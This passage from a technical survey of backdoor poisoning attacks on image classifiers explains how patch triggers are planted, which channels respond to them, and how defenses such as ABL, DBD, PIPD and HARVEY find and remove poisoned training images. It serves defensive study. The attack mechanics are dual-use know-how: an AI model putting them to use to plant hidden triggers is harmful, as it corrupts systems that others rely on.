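They define memorization capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of labeling the k sets, some available classifier gives them those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. For example, the corner pixel that Gu and colleagues brightened is always zero in clean handwritten digits, so its weight in a linear classifier never affects a clean digit's score and can have any value. The classifier can therefore contain a rule about this pixel that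 doesn't change its output on any clean digit.

Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if this capacity, counted over the sets of stamped images that the attacker can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no attack can succeed by their definition. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, the capacity is zero because the data fill a solid region on both sides of a linear boundary, and any linear classifier that gives a different label to some part of the region also misclassifies ordinary inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps.

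The number of poisoned images that guarantees success does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoning rate can become arbitrarily small as the training set grows. This is consistent with the face-recognition attack of Chen and colleagues, which used 50 poisoned images among 600,000. The guarantee is of little use for deep networks, because the number of poisoned images it requires grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, the guarantee would require far more than 50 images.

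The theorems also do not cover how quickly a network learns the patch. They assume a classifier that already fits all the training labels, and a network with plenty of spare capacity could still learn the patch last.

### Triggers and natural features

If networks learn a patch quickly because it is constant, local and tied to one label, they should also quickly learn any natural feature with those properties, such as the hospital token. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature.

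They support this with three cases. First, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to output "cat". Second, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to other pictures made an ordinary ImageNet network output "tennis ball". Third, they cite earlier research in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to output "deer", as a trigger would, even though nobody had planted the antlers.

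These cases illustrate the claim but don't prove that detection must fail. They also support the claim better than the standard patch attack would, because in all three the label matches the picture. In the standard attack, a frog labelled "airplane" is mislabelled with or without the patch, and anyone who knows what frogs look like can notice. That knowledge is itself an assumption about clean data, so the case doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the necessary assumption can be modest, such as a small set of correctly labelled images. *EX-RAY* (2021) makes a different assumption, treating a trigger as planted if it shares few features with the target class. This rule would recognize antlers as a natural feature of deer, but it could also miss a trigger that an attacker had built to resemble the target class.

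Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the amount by which the model's output on images with that feature improves when the training set contains one more such image:

strength(k) = output(k + 1) − output(k),

where output(k) is the average result over many models that each trained on exactly k images with the feature. They prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training image accurately enough, the solution of a certain optimization problem identifies exactly the poisoned images.

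To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one in at least 97% of cases. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate, the figure was only 60.9%. Each random half contained about 1,250 stamped images, and the networks learned the trigger so well from these that additional ones made no difference, so the trigger's estimated strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 stamped images each, the figure rose to 99.34%. Even a very effective trigger can therefore look weak by this measure if the training set contains enough copies of it.

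The patch is still a shortcut on this view, but a defender who finds a shortcut can't assume that someone planted it. A network that learns a group of images unusually fast may have learned to use a stamped patch or a harmless regularity in the clean data.

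## Which neurons and channels respond to the trigger

A backdoored network stores the patch rule in its weights. Several research groups have looked for the part of the network that carries this rule, and they often describe it as a small set of "backdoor neurons". That description combines three claims: some channels respond strongly to the patch, the attack needs these channels, and these few channels are enough for the attack to work. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own experiment.

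To find which channels respond to the trigger, researchers run the same images through the network with and without the patch and compare the activations. To test whether the attack needs certain channels, they switch those channels off and measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy again. To test whether the channels are enough on their own, they run unstamped images, set only those channels to the values that a stamped image would produce, and check whether the network outputs the target class.

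Suppose two channels detect the patch, and either one can raise the "airplane" score enough for the classifier to predict "airplane". Switching off one channel at a time would not change the prediction, so this test would suggest that the attack needs neither. Another channel might respond just as strongly because it detects contrast in the patch's corner of the image, but have no effect on the prediction because later layers give it almost no weight.

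### Average activations with and without the trigger

Gu and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons on their traffic-sign detector, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels. They averaged the activations over clean images and over stamped images, then took the difference. Three groups of channels stood out, which according to the paper are active if and only if the sticker is present. The paper also reports that the sticker does not affect the other channels.

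Gu and colleagues gave each stamped sign a randomly chosen wrong label, so the network in this comparison had no target class, and the three groups can't represent "speed-limit sign" or any other single answer. They detect the sticker, and later layers use that signal to produce a wrong classification.

An average activation cannot show that a channel activates "if and only if" the trigger is present. A channel that is at 0 on 99% of clean images and at 5 on the rest averages 0.05, which looks like zero on a plot.

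In their digit networks, Gu and colleagues instead looked at the first layer's weights and found filters that seemed dedicated to recognizing the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network. They suggest this is partly because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may detect the stickers using several layers. A patch on CIFAR-10 that always has the same pixels in the same corner is closer to the digit case. But a filter's weights don't show how often it responds to ordinary images. A filter that detects one bright pixel might also respond to the tip of a pen stroke.

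In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues repeated the activation comparison on a face-recognition network. Their data set had 100 pictures of each of 1,283 people. They pasted the same pair of sunglasses on the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and labelled these pictures as one target person. The trained network classified 97.8% of clean test pictures correctly and assigned all stamped ones to the target. In the last convolutional layer, some channels were dormant on clean faces and clearly active on faces with the sunglasses. They report the same for a speech-recognition network with a noise pattern as the trigger.

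Both comparisons used only the backdoored network. A network trained on clean data would also respond to a yellow square or to sunglasses, because its filters detect edges and colours. Without such a network as a baseline, it is unclear how much of the response comes from the poisoned training.

Liu and colleagues then removed channels, starting with those least active on clean images. The face attack eventually failed while clean accuracy hardly changed, so the attack depended on at least some of the removed channels. But by then they had removed more than two thirds of the layer's channels, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack depended on only a few.

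### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, put a number on the response of each channel. They call it the trigger-activated change. For channel k it is

trigger-activated change = average over images x of ‖F_k(T(x)) − F_k(x)‖,

where F_k(x) is the output map of the channel for image x, T stamps the image, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

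Suppose a channel's map has four numbers. On one image, the map is (0, 1, 0, 2) without the patch and (3, 1, 0, 6) with it. The difference is (3, 0, 0, 4), which has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5. On a second image, the patch changes a single number by 1, so the length is 1. The channel's trigger-activated change is the average of the two lengths, which is 3. If another channel has lengths of 0.2 and 0.4, its trigger-activated change is 0.3, so the first channel responds ten times as strongly.

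The comparison uses the same pictures with and without the trigger, so differences between classes, such as frogs and airplanes, don't affect it. It requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have, so Zheng and colleagues use it to study backdoors rather than to remove them.

A high value can also mean different things. A channel that rises from 0 to 5 gets the same value as one that rises from 20 to 25 or falls from 5 to 0, although only the first outputs zero without the patch. The formula uses the output before ReLU, so a move from −5 to −3 counts as a change of 2 even though ReLU turns both into zero. Larger maps also get larger values. If the patch changed every number by 0.1, the result would be 3.2 for a 32×32 map and 0.4 for a 4×4 map, so early layers are hard to compare with late ones.

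Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use the same name for a different quantity. They average the signed differences in activation. If the patch raises a unit's activation by 3 on one image and lowers it by 3 on another, their version gives 0, while Zheng and colleagues' version gives 3. The signed average captures the patch's consistent effects, but it can miss a unit where the effect depends on the image.

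### How the response is distributed

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, then measured how much each channel's activation changed when the patch was added to an image. In some layers, outlying channels changed far more than the rest. Most of these channels also had unusually large weights by the measure the researchers used to choose channels for removal. Removing the channels it selected lowered the attack success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.38%.

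The paper shows the distribution as a scatter plot and doesn't give the number of outlier channels or their share of the total change, so "a small number of channels" describes how the plot looks. A statement such as "5 of 512 channels account for half of the summed change" would be more precise.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) compared 12 attacks, including BadNets, far more than the earlier work had examined. They plotted the trigger-activated change for 512 channels of ResNet-18, and included a network without a backdoor, a baseline the earlier work lacked. Their BadNets network, trained with 5% of the images poisoned, had a clean accuracy of 93.13% and an attack success rate of 100%. The values were substantially higher in the backdoored networks, and a limited number of channels stood out when sorted by value.

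The 512 channels are apparently all in the last group of layers before the final classification, so this plot shows the distribution over channels but not over depth. The layer-by-layer evidence for a patch in a convolutional network is still Zheng and colleagues' observation that the outliers occur in only some layers. Iwahana and colleagues argue that depth matters less than one might think, because the effects of earlier layers accumulate in the last one. Their argument holds for any effect that reaches the output, but it doesn't show where the network first detects the patch, which a defender might need to know to remove the detector.

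Xu, Koffas and colleagues also tested whether the attacks need these channels. They set channels to zero if their trigger-activated change was above a threshold, and tried many thresholds. For each of the ten attacks tested, at least one threshold kept clean accuracy high and made the attack success rate low. This is better evidence than removing channels that are dormant on clean images, because the researchers selected channels by their response to the trigger. However, they knew the trigger and could see afterwards which threshold had worked, so the result shows that removable channels exist but not that a defender could find them.

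A retraining method called FT-SAM gives some further support. It uses clean images and no information about the trigger, and it reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 2.84%. When Xu, Koffas and colleagues compared the weights before and after retraining, a few of the 512 channels had changed much more than the rest. However, FT-SAM shrinks unusually large weights, so it would tend to change a few channels most in any network with such outliers.

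None of these experiments shows that the few channels are enough to make the attack work on their own. When removing them stops the attack, they may have supplied only part of the signal, and many weaker channels the rest. Suppose the target class needs a score of 10 to win, and five strong channels contribute 6 while a hundred weak ones contribute 5. Removing the strong channels stops the attack, even though their 6 points would not be enough alone. Attacks that directly edit a network's weights show that a narrow path through the network can be enough, but ordinary training on poisoned images does not necessarily produce one.

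Not every successful backdoor concentrates its response in a few channels. Xu, Koffas and colleagues designed an attack that spreads the response over more channels, and removing those with the highest values then also reduced clean accuracy.

### Maximum activations on traffic signs

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied a small square trigger on German traffic signs, using AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The researchers summarized the activations of the 128 units in its last convolutional layer by their sum, the square root of their sum of squares, and their maximum. Adding the square increased all three measures, with the largest increase in the maximum.

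An invented example shows why this pattern suggests a concentrated response. Suppose nine units are at 3 and a tenth is at 2, and the patch raises the tenth to 12. The sum grows from 29 to 39, about a third. The root of the sum of squares grows from 9.2 to 15, about 63%. The maximum grows from 3 to 12, or 300%. If the patch instead raised each of the ten units by 1, the sum would still grow by 10, but the maximum would grow only from 3 to 4.

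Xu and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that matter most to the score of a chosen class. In the backdoored network, the region highlighted for the target class was on the square. In a network trained on clean data, adding the square hardly changed the highlighted regions. This makes it more plausible that the backdoored network responds to the square because of the poisoned training, and not just because the pattern is eye-catching.

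Removing the channels with high activations, using a threshold of 7, reduced the attack success rate on stamped signs from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. The strongest channels therefore seem to carry only part of the attack. Other channels may have carried enough of the signal to keep the attack partly working, or the threshold may have missed some important ones. The attack was also initially weaker than usual, and a network that has learned the trigger less thoroughly may represent it differently from one that assigns every stamped image to the target class.

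### Separation in the last layers

A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates. In a layer with 512 channels, for example, the average activation of each channel over its map gives an image's position in a 512-dimensional space. If the patch changes some of these averages by similar amounts in every image, the changes together move all stamped images in roughly the same direction.

The network can assign two images to the same class even when they are far apart in this space. With ten classes, the output depends only on ten weighted sums of the 512 coordinates, and very different points can give the same sums. A real airplane can get a high "airplane" score because of its wings, and a stamped frog can get one because of the patch.

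Two defenses from 2018 use this separation to search the training data for poisoned images. Activation clustering splits the training images with the same label into two groups according to their activations in a late layer. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which the activations of these images vary most and flags the images furthest out along it. Both work best when the separation between poisoned and clean images is larger than the ordinary variation within the class.

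How easily such a method succeeds depends on the number of poisoned images as well as the distance. Let q be the share of stamped images among those labelled "airplane" and d the distance between the centres of the stamped and the clean group. The separation then adds

q (1 − q) d²

to the variance along the line that connects the centres. Suppose that the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and d is 4. With 5,000 stamped images next to 5,000 real airplanes, the added variance is 4, and this direction clearly stands out. With 500 stamped images it is about 1.3. With 50 it is only 0.16, and random variation or some natural difference between airplanes could easily hide it, even though each stamped image is as far from the airplanes as before.

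A separate cluster of stamped images is weaker evidence about the trigger than a change measured on the same pictures with and without the patch. The stamped images labelled "airplane" show frogs, trucks and horses, while most of the other images with that label show airplanes. The stamped images might cluster separately because they don't look like airplanes, even if the patch barely changed their activations. In the training experiments of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the cluster of stamped images later split into smaller ones, perhaps according to what the pictures showed. Comparing stamped frogs with the same frogs unstamped would isolate the patch's effect.

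Xu, Koffas and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that triggers people can hardly see may stand out more inside the network than a visible patch or a blended picture. They conjecture that an attack that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger internal response to succeed. In a test that split the last-layer features into those that support the correct answer and those that don't, warping and input-specific patterns were among the triggers with the most prominent backdoor features.

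For each class, Iwahana and colleagues compute the shift that a backdoor would need in the final layer, which is the smallest fixed change to the activations that makes the network assign every clean image in a small reference set to that class. Suppose there are two classes, and the "airplane" score trails the "frog" score by 6 on the image where the gap is largest. If raising one unit by 1 reduces the gap by 1, and raising another by 1 reduces it by 3, the smallest sufficient change is (0.6, 1.8), since 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.8 = 6, with most of the change on the unit that has the larger effect.

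On a backdoored ResNet-18, the change computed for the target class strongly resembled the actual trigger-activated change. This fixed change makes the network assign clean images to the target class without any patch, which comes close to testing whether a given response is enough to produce that class. But the change covers all units of the last layer rather than a chosen few. Iwahana and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on the final weights, such a change exists for every class, including classes that nobody has attacked, so its existence isn't a sign of a backdoor. They treat an unusually small change for one class as the sign.

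They justify this partly by arguing that a trigger alters the image only a little, so the shift in the last layer must be small too. That doesn't follow, because a network can amplify a small difference. The outliers that Zheng and colleagues found show that a nine-pixel patch can greatly change some channels. But the method only requires the shift to be small compared with the distance that other classes require, which may still be true.

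### Dedicated or shared channels

Gu and colleagues call the channels they found "dedicated" to the backdoor. This can mean that a channel activates only when the patch is present, or that the network doesn't need it for the main task. A channel that responds weakly to many clean images may be unnecessary for that task because other channels carry the same information. Another may be inactive on almost all clean images but still matter for classifying a few rare ones.

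An experiment in *BadNets* raises doubts about whether the channels that respond to the trigger are silent on clean images. Gu and colleagues reused the convolutional layers of their American traffic-sign network for Swedish signs and retrained only the layers after them. The channels that had responded to the sticker on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. They then multiplied the incoming weights of these channels by up to 100, expecting this to strengthen the attack without much effect on clean images.

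| Factor | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on stamped Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The attack became stronger, which supports the claim that these channels influence the output. But at a factor of 100, accuracy on clean signs was 15.5 points lower. The channels may have responded slightly to clean images too, and the larger weights would have amplified those responses.

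Another possibility is that a constant term, the bias, had kept the channels at zero. If a channel's weighted inputs add up to 1 on a clean image and its bias is −3, the sum is −2 and ReLU outputs 0. If the weights are multiplied by 10 and the bias is unchanged, the sum becomes 10 − 3 = 7 and the channel is active. In that case, the channel really was inactive on clean images before the change, but only because the bias suppressed its response.

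For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the main task seems mostly able to do without the channels that respond to the trigger. Xu, Koffas and colleagues could remove the channels with a high trigger-activated change and keep clean accuracy high. In the traffic-sign network of Xu and colleagues, the overlap between the channels used for the trigger and for the main task looks larger. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 reduced the attack success rate by another 5.4 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, so the additional channels served both purposes. The highest activation on clean images was 32.3, so even the threshold of 7 probably removed channels that clean images use.

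An attacker can also deliberately put the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same channels, as Liu and colleagues did in an attack designed for a defender who prunes. Ordinary training often produces dedicated channels, at least to some extent, but a backdoor can work without them.

Average clean accuracy may hide a drop in accuracy on the target class. If that class is airplane, a channel that detects a bright checkerboard might also help the classifier recognize airplanes, for example by responding to rows of windows. Removing the channel could then lower accuracy on airplanes while barely changing the average. For each channel with a high trigger-activated change, researchers could report the share of each class's clean images that activate it and how much accuracy each class loses when they remove it.

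### Vision transformers

Vision transformers represent each tile of the image as a list of numbers, called a token, and have no convolutional channels after the first step. Many designs add a class token, which collects information from the tiles and determines the final answer. Each layer adds its results to the tokens, so every later layer can use them.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* looks for the trigger as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations. The researchers subtract each clean image's activations from those of its stamped copy and average the differences, which gives the signed trigger-activated change of a whole layer. They then add this average difference to the activations of clean images as the network processes them. Separately, they change the weights so that no layer can write anything along that direction.

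For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would output (5, 0), the part along the direction has a length of 5 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) removes that part and leaves the part at right angles to the direction, (3.2, −2.4), unchanged.

The researchers applied this to 33 transformers with several kinds of trigger, all with an attack success rate of at least 90%. The triggers on CIFAR-10 included the BadNets patch.

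| Data set | Networks | Attack success rate | Clean images assigned to the target class after adding the direction | Attack success rate after removing it | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 93.7% | 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

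The average is higher on CIFAR-100 because of the blended trigger. For every other attack, removing the direction brought the success rate below 5%. This is the most complete evidence so far, because the same experiments test both whether the attack needs the direction and whether the direction alone is enough.

The table's figures for adding the direction come from adding the average difference between stamped and clean images to all tokens. Near the input, this difference is little more than the patch itself in the network's internal format, so adding it is almost the same as stamping the image. For fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch, this works from the earliest layers. A more informative test adds the difference only to the class token, which contains what the network has already gathered from the tiles. In that test, the network assigned an average of 67.6% of clean images to the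 target class.

In the class-token test, adding the difference has almost no effect in early layers, then becomes effective over two or three layers, whose position depends on the attack. In two other transformer designs with the BadNets patch, the transfer happened only in the last few layers. Information about the patch therefore seems to stay with its tile for much of the computation before it reaches the part of the network that determines the answer.

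In a transformer, attention heads determine how much each token takes from the others. According to *DetectViT* (2026), a visible patch draws all the heads in a layer to its location, even though they normally attend to different things. When a faint trigger covers the whole image, some heads attend to almost all the tiles that carry it, and others only to the most conspicuous ones. If this holds generally, a transformer's response to a patch is concentrated in one place in the image but shared by all heads.

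A single direction may lie along one channel of the token or have a small component in every channel. According to the transformer study, features in these networks need not line up with individual neurons. If the direction is spread out, a defender who switches off whole neurons would have to remove many of them, each of which also carries information for the main task. Removing the direction from the weights avoids this problem, but the researchers needed the trigger to compute the direction.

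## Finding poisoned training images by their low loss

If a network learns poisoned images before clean ones, a defender who controls training can look for the poisoned ones among the images with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues based their 2021 defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), on this idea. Deleting low-loss images doesn't work well on its own, because poisoned images stand out only once the network has learned the trigger, and many clean images also reach a low loss if training continues long enough. ABL therefore keeps the loss of clean images high while it searches, then makes the network unlearn the trigger.

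### Anti-Backdoor Learning step by step

During the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces the loss ℓ of each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where γ is a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, and the sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. While an image's loss is above 0.5, this is the ordinary loss and training lowers it. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training raises the loss again. Ordinary images therefore hover around a loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the labelled class.

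The same rule applies to poisoned images, so it isn't obvious why their loss doesn't hover near the threshold too. Li and colleagues say only that it drops fast enough to escape. Cross-entropy probably helps, because the size of its gradient with respect to the labelled class's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. That size is 0.39 at the threshold, where p = 0.61, but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. All stamped images depend on the same patch, so a few large steps can carry their losses far below the threshold together, where the push back up is much weaker.

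After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues measured isolation precision, the share of these images that are poisoned, for the BadNets patch at a 10% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, precision was 26% with the ordinary loss and 100% with a threshold of γ = 0.5. The same change raised precision from 89% to 100% on the German traffic signs and from 21% to 100% on the ImageNet subset. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100% on all three datasets.

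ABL's loss formula isn't the only one that works. Li and colleagues also tried the "flooding" loss, |ℓ − b| + b, which other researchers had proposed to reduce overfitting. If b equals γ, its gradient matches that of ABL's loss everywhere except at the threshold. The two losses worked about equally well against four attacks, though ABL's did slightly better on two. If the code applies both formulas to each image separately, this difference can only be due to chance.

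They also compared ABL with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which search the activations of a late layer. Both found the BadNets patch with high precision but did poorly on triggers that cover the whole image. So low loss is only one of several signs a defender can use to find a simple patch.

ABL next trains the network on the full training set for 60 epochs with the ordinary loss. This stage restores clean accuracy, since the threshold kept the network from learning the clean images well. ABL uses data augmentation only in this stage, so random cropping can't remove the patch during the earlier search for poisoned images. In the last 20 epochs, gradient ascent raises the loss on the isolated images, using a step size one thousandth of the initial one.

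### Why 500 images are enough for unlearning but not for cleaning

Isolating and discarding 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images only lowers the poisoning rate from 10% to 9.1%, because 4,500 of the remaining 49,500 images are still poisoned. When Li and colleagues did this and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%. They tried nine other repairs with the same 500 images, including shuffling labels and adding noise, and none brought the success rate below 99.9%.

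Unlearning lowered it to 3.04%. In the formula that Li and colleagues give for this stage, training minimizes

average loss on the other images − average loss on the isolated images.

Because these are separate averages, each of the 500 isolated images counts 99 times as much as one of the other 49,500. The 4,500 stamped images still in the training set make up only an eleventh of those 49,500. So at the start of unlearning, when all stamped images have a similarly low loss, the push to forget the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the push to keep it. Because every stamped image has the same patch and label, raising the loss on some of them also raises it on the rest.

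This advantage shrinks as the poisoning rate rises, to about two to one at 50% and about 1.4 to one at 70%. ABL still reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch to 4.98% at 50% poisoning and 5.02% at 70%, although clean accuracy at 50% fell from 75.31% to 70.52%. Blended images and input-specific triggers were harder to unlearn. At 70% poisoning, they still succeeded on 62.28% and 69.36% of stamped images, respectively.

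Discarding the isolated images can work if there are enough of them. When Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images, retraining without them lowered the attack success rate to 11.21%. At least half of the discarded images must have been clean, but clean accuracy was still 86.02%. Discarding thus needs a set that contains nearly all the poisoned images (high recall), while unlearning needs a small set that is mostly poisoned (high precision).

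ABL's clean accuracy of 86.11% was slightly higher than the undefended network's 85.43%, but this may be because ABL used data augmentation for 60 epochs, while the undefended network trained without it.

### Poisoned images with a high loss

DBD, the defense in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), looks for poisoned images among those with high loss. It first trains most of the network by self-supervised learning, which uses the pictures without their labels, so the network can't connect the patch with "airplane" during this stage. A common method is to make the network produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports that the self-supervised stage lasts 1,000 epochs and that the final layers then train on the labels for only 10.

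In such a network, a stamped frog should still have activations like those of other frogs. The final layers classify it as a frog, so its "airplane" label gives it a high loss, as in Turner and colleagues' test with a classifier trained on clean images. DBD keeps the labels for the half of the training set with the lowest loss and ignores the rest of the labels. It then trains the whole network on the labeled and unlabeled images together, which is known as semi-supervised learning.

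This method misses stamped images that were already labeled correctly. If an attacker picks the images to stamp at random, about a tenth of them already show airplanes, so their loss is low and they stay in the trusted half. Zhao and Wressnegger observed this and reported that such images can make the network learn the trigger again. In their test with 5,000 stamped CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18, 727 stamped images remained in the trusted half. About 500 of the 5,000 would have been airplanes, which could explain most of the 727.

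In a clean-label attack, every stamped image has a correct label. In the same test, DBD put 50.46% of these images in the suspect half, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the attack success rate was 100%.

ASD, from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), also treats a low loss as a sign of a clean image, and it starts from a small set of images known to be clean. It first selects the lowest-loss images in each class to treat as clean, and later selects those with the lowest loss across the whole training set. Selecting class by class for longer failed against the BadNets patch at a 20% poisoning rate, probably because so many images with the target label were stamped.

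But some clean images also have a high loss because they are hard to classify. To recover these, ASD briefly trains a copy of the network and measures how much each image's loss falls. A large drop suggests a poisoned image, since the network learns the trigger quickly, and a small one suggests a difficult clean image. ABL also relies on the trigger being learned quickly, but it measures the level of the loss rather than the change.

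### Splitting on transformations and channels

D-ST, a defense from 2022, measures how much rotating or otherwise transforming an image changes its activations. The activations of poisoned images tend to change more, perhaps because rotating a stamped image moves the patch away from where the network learned to detect it. D-ST marks the 20% of images whose activations change least as clean, the 5% whose activations change most as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain.

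*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds that poisoned images are more robust to perturbation than clean ones. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, because Pu and colleagues disturb only a randomly placed part of the image, which usually leaves a corner patch intact. The patch alone can keep the prediction at "airplane", while the classifier may need the changed part to recognize a clean frog.

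PIPD combines low loss with the channel responses described in the previous section. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, first train with ABL's loss. They take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as examples of poisoned images and the 20% with the highest loss as examples of clean ones. For each channel they then compute

difference = highest activation among the poisoned examples − (mean + 3 standard deviations among the clean examples).

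Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the clean examples, and reaches 5 on one of the poisoned examples. The difference is 5 − (0.2 + 3 × 0.1) = 4.5. A channel with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a highest activation of 6 has a difference of only 1, even though it reaches a higher value. PIPD selects the channels with the largest differences in each layer, sums their activations for every training image and splits the images into two groups by this sum. It then adds the clean group to its clean examples and repeats the procedure.

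PIPD works despite mistakes in the initial search because it uses the highest activation, so a few stamped images are enough to reveal a channel that responds to the patch. Even when Chen, Wu and Zhou replaced 80% of the poisoned examples with clean images, PIPD found every image with the BadNets patch and flagged no clean ones. Repeating the process matters more at high poisoning rates. At a 20% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 99.81% after one round and 0.54% after two.

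CBD, a defense from 2023, trains two networks without dividing the training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes the trigger in CBD as a confounder, something that creates a misleading connection between picture and label. The first network trains on all the data for a few epochs, long enough to learn the trigger but not much of the main task. The second then learns to classify while keeping its activations as independent as possible of the first network's. Choosing when to stop the first network is delicate, and the result used for CBD was the best from three, five or eight epochs.

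### HARVEY and its backdoored reference network

Zhao and Wressnegger's defense, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the trigger and little else. They argue that this is easier than training a clean reference network on poisoned data, because the trigger is easier to learn than the main task.

1. An ordinary network trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. HARVEY takes the half of the images with the lowest loss as its first suspects. If this half contains all 5,000 stamped images, its poisoning rate is 20% instead of 10%.
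2. A new network trains on the suspects for ten epochs, then spends one epoch unlearning the other images that it classifies according to their labels. HARVEY uses it to score the whole dataset again and divides the images into suspects and clean ones. The half of the suspects with the lowest loss, plus a few images from any class that would otherwise be missing, form the training set for the next of 20 rounds.
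3. By the last round, the network assigns a low loss to many real airplanes as well, since they have the same label as the stamped images. HARVEY returns to the network from the first round, which can still tell the two apart, and uses it to pick clean images out of the suspects.
4. A final network trains from scratch on the images that remain, with the usual data augmentation.

HARVEY scores each image by its reverse cross-entropy, C(1 − p), where C is a constant and p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. Zhao and Wressnegger report that this separates poisoned from clean images better than ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. But both losses fall as p rises, so with the same network they rank the images in the same order, and the choice between them matters only when a fixed cut-off is used. HARVEY's cut-off, C/2, always corresponds to p = 0.5. In their test of ordinary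 cross-entropy, the cut-off was a loss of 5.0, which flags every image with p above about 0.007. Clean accuracy was 89.85% in that test, compared with 93.34% using reverse cross-entropy. A cut-off of 0.69 would have given the same split as HARVEY's, so the test shows the effect of changing the cut-off rather than the formula.

Pu and colleagues used a similar strategy a year earlier. They perturbed the images to find some clean ones, made the network unlearn those, and assumed that every image the resulting network misclassified was clean.

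### Re-tests on a patch trigger

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four earlier defenses at a 10% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger was a coloured 2-by-2-pixel patch. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, it was a small picture of an apple. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Defense | WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet34, Tiny ImageNet |
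|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 89.80% | 100%, 93.80% | 100%, 57.03% |
| ABL | 4.46%, 82.72% | 0.37%, 90.67% | 0.00%, 46.26% |
| DBD | 6.61%, 70.53% | 14.65%, 93.24% | 100%, 50.88% |
| D-ST | 99.97%, 89.04% | 0.01%, 92.27% | 0.16%, 56.10% |
| CBD | 1.06%, 87.95% | 1.48%, 88.19% | 0.27%, 49.21% |
| HARVEY | 1.50%, 89.52% | 0.56%, 93.34% | 0.00%, 57.83% |

ABL stopped the attack in all three cases, but clean accuracy fell by 7.1, 3.1 and 10.8 points. Much of this loss may come from unlearning. Chen, Wu and Zhou compared ABL's unlearning with their own version on the same isolated images. With ABL's, clean accuracy fell sharply along with the attack success rate. Clean accuracy stayed high with their version, which raises the loss on an isolated image only while the network still assigns it to the labelled class.

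With the same images and patch, D-ST blocked the attack almost completely on ResNet18 but failed on the smaller WideResNet. Zhao and Wressnegger also report the precision and recall of the split for the three defenses that divide the training set, and these figures explain the result.

| Defense | WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet34, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
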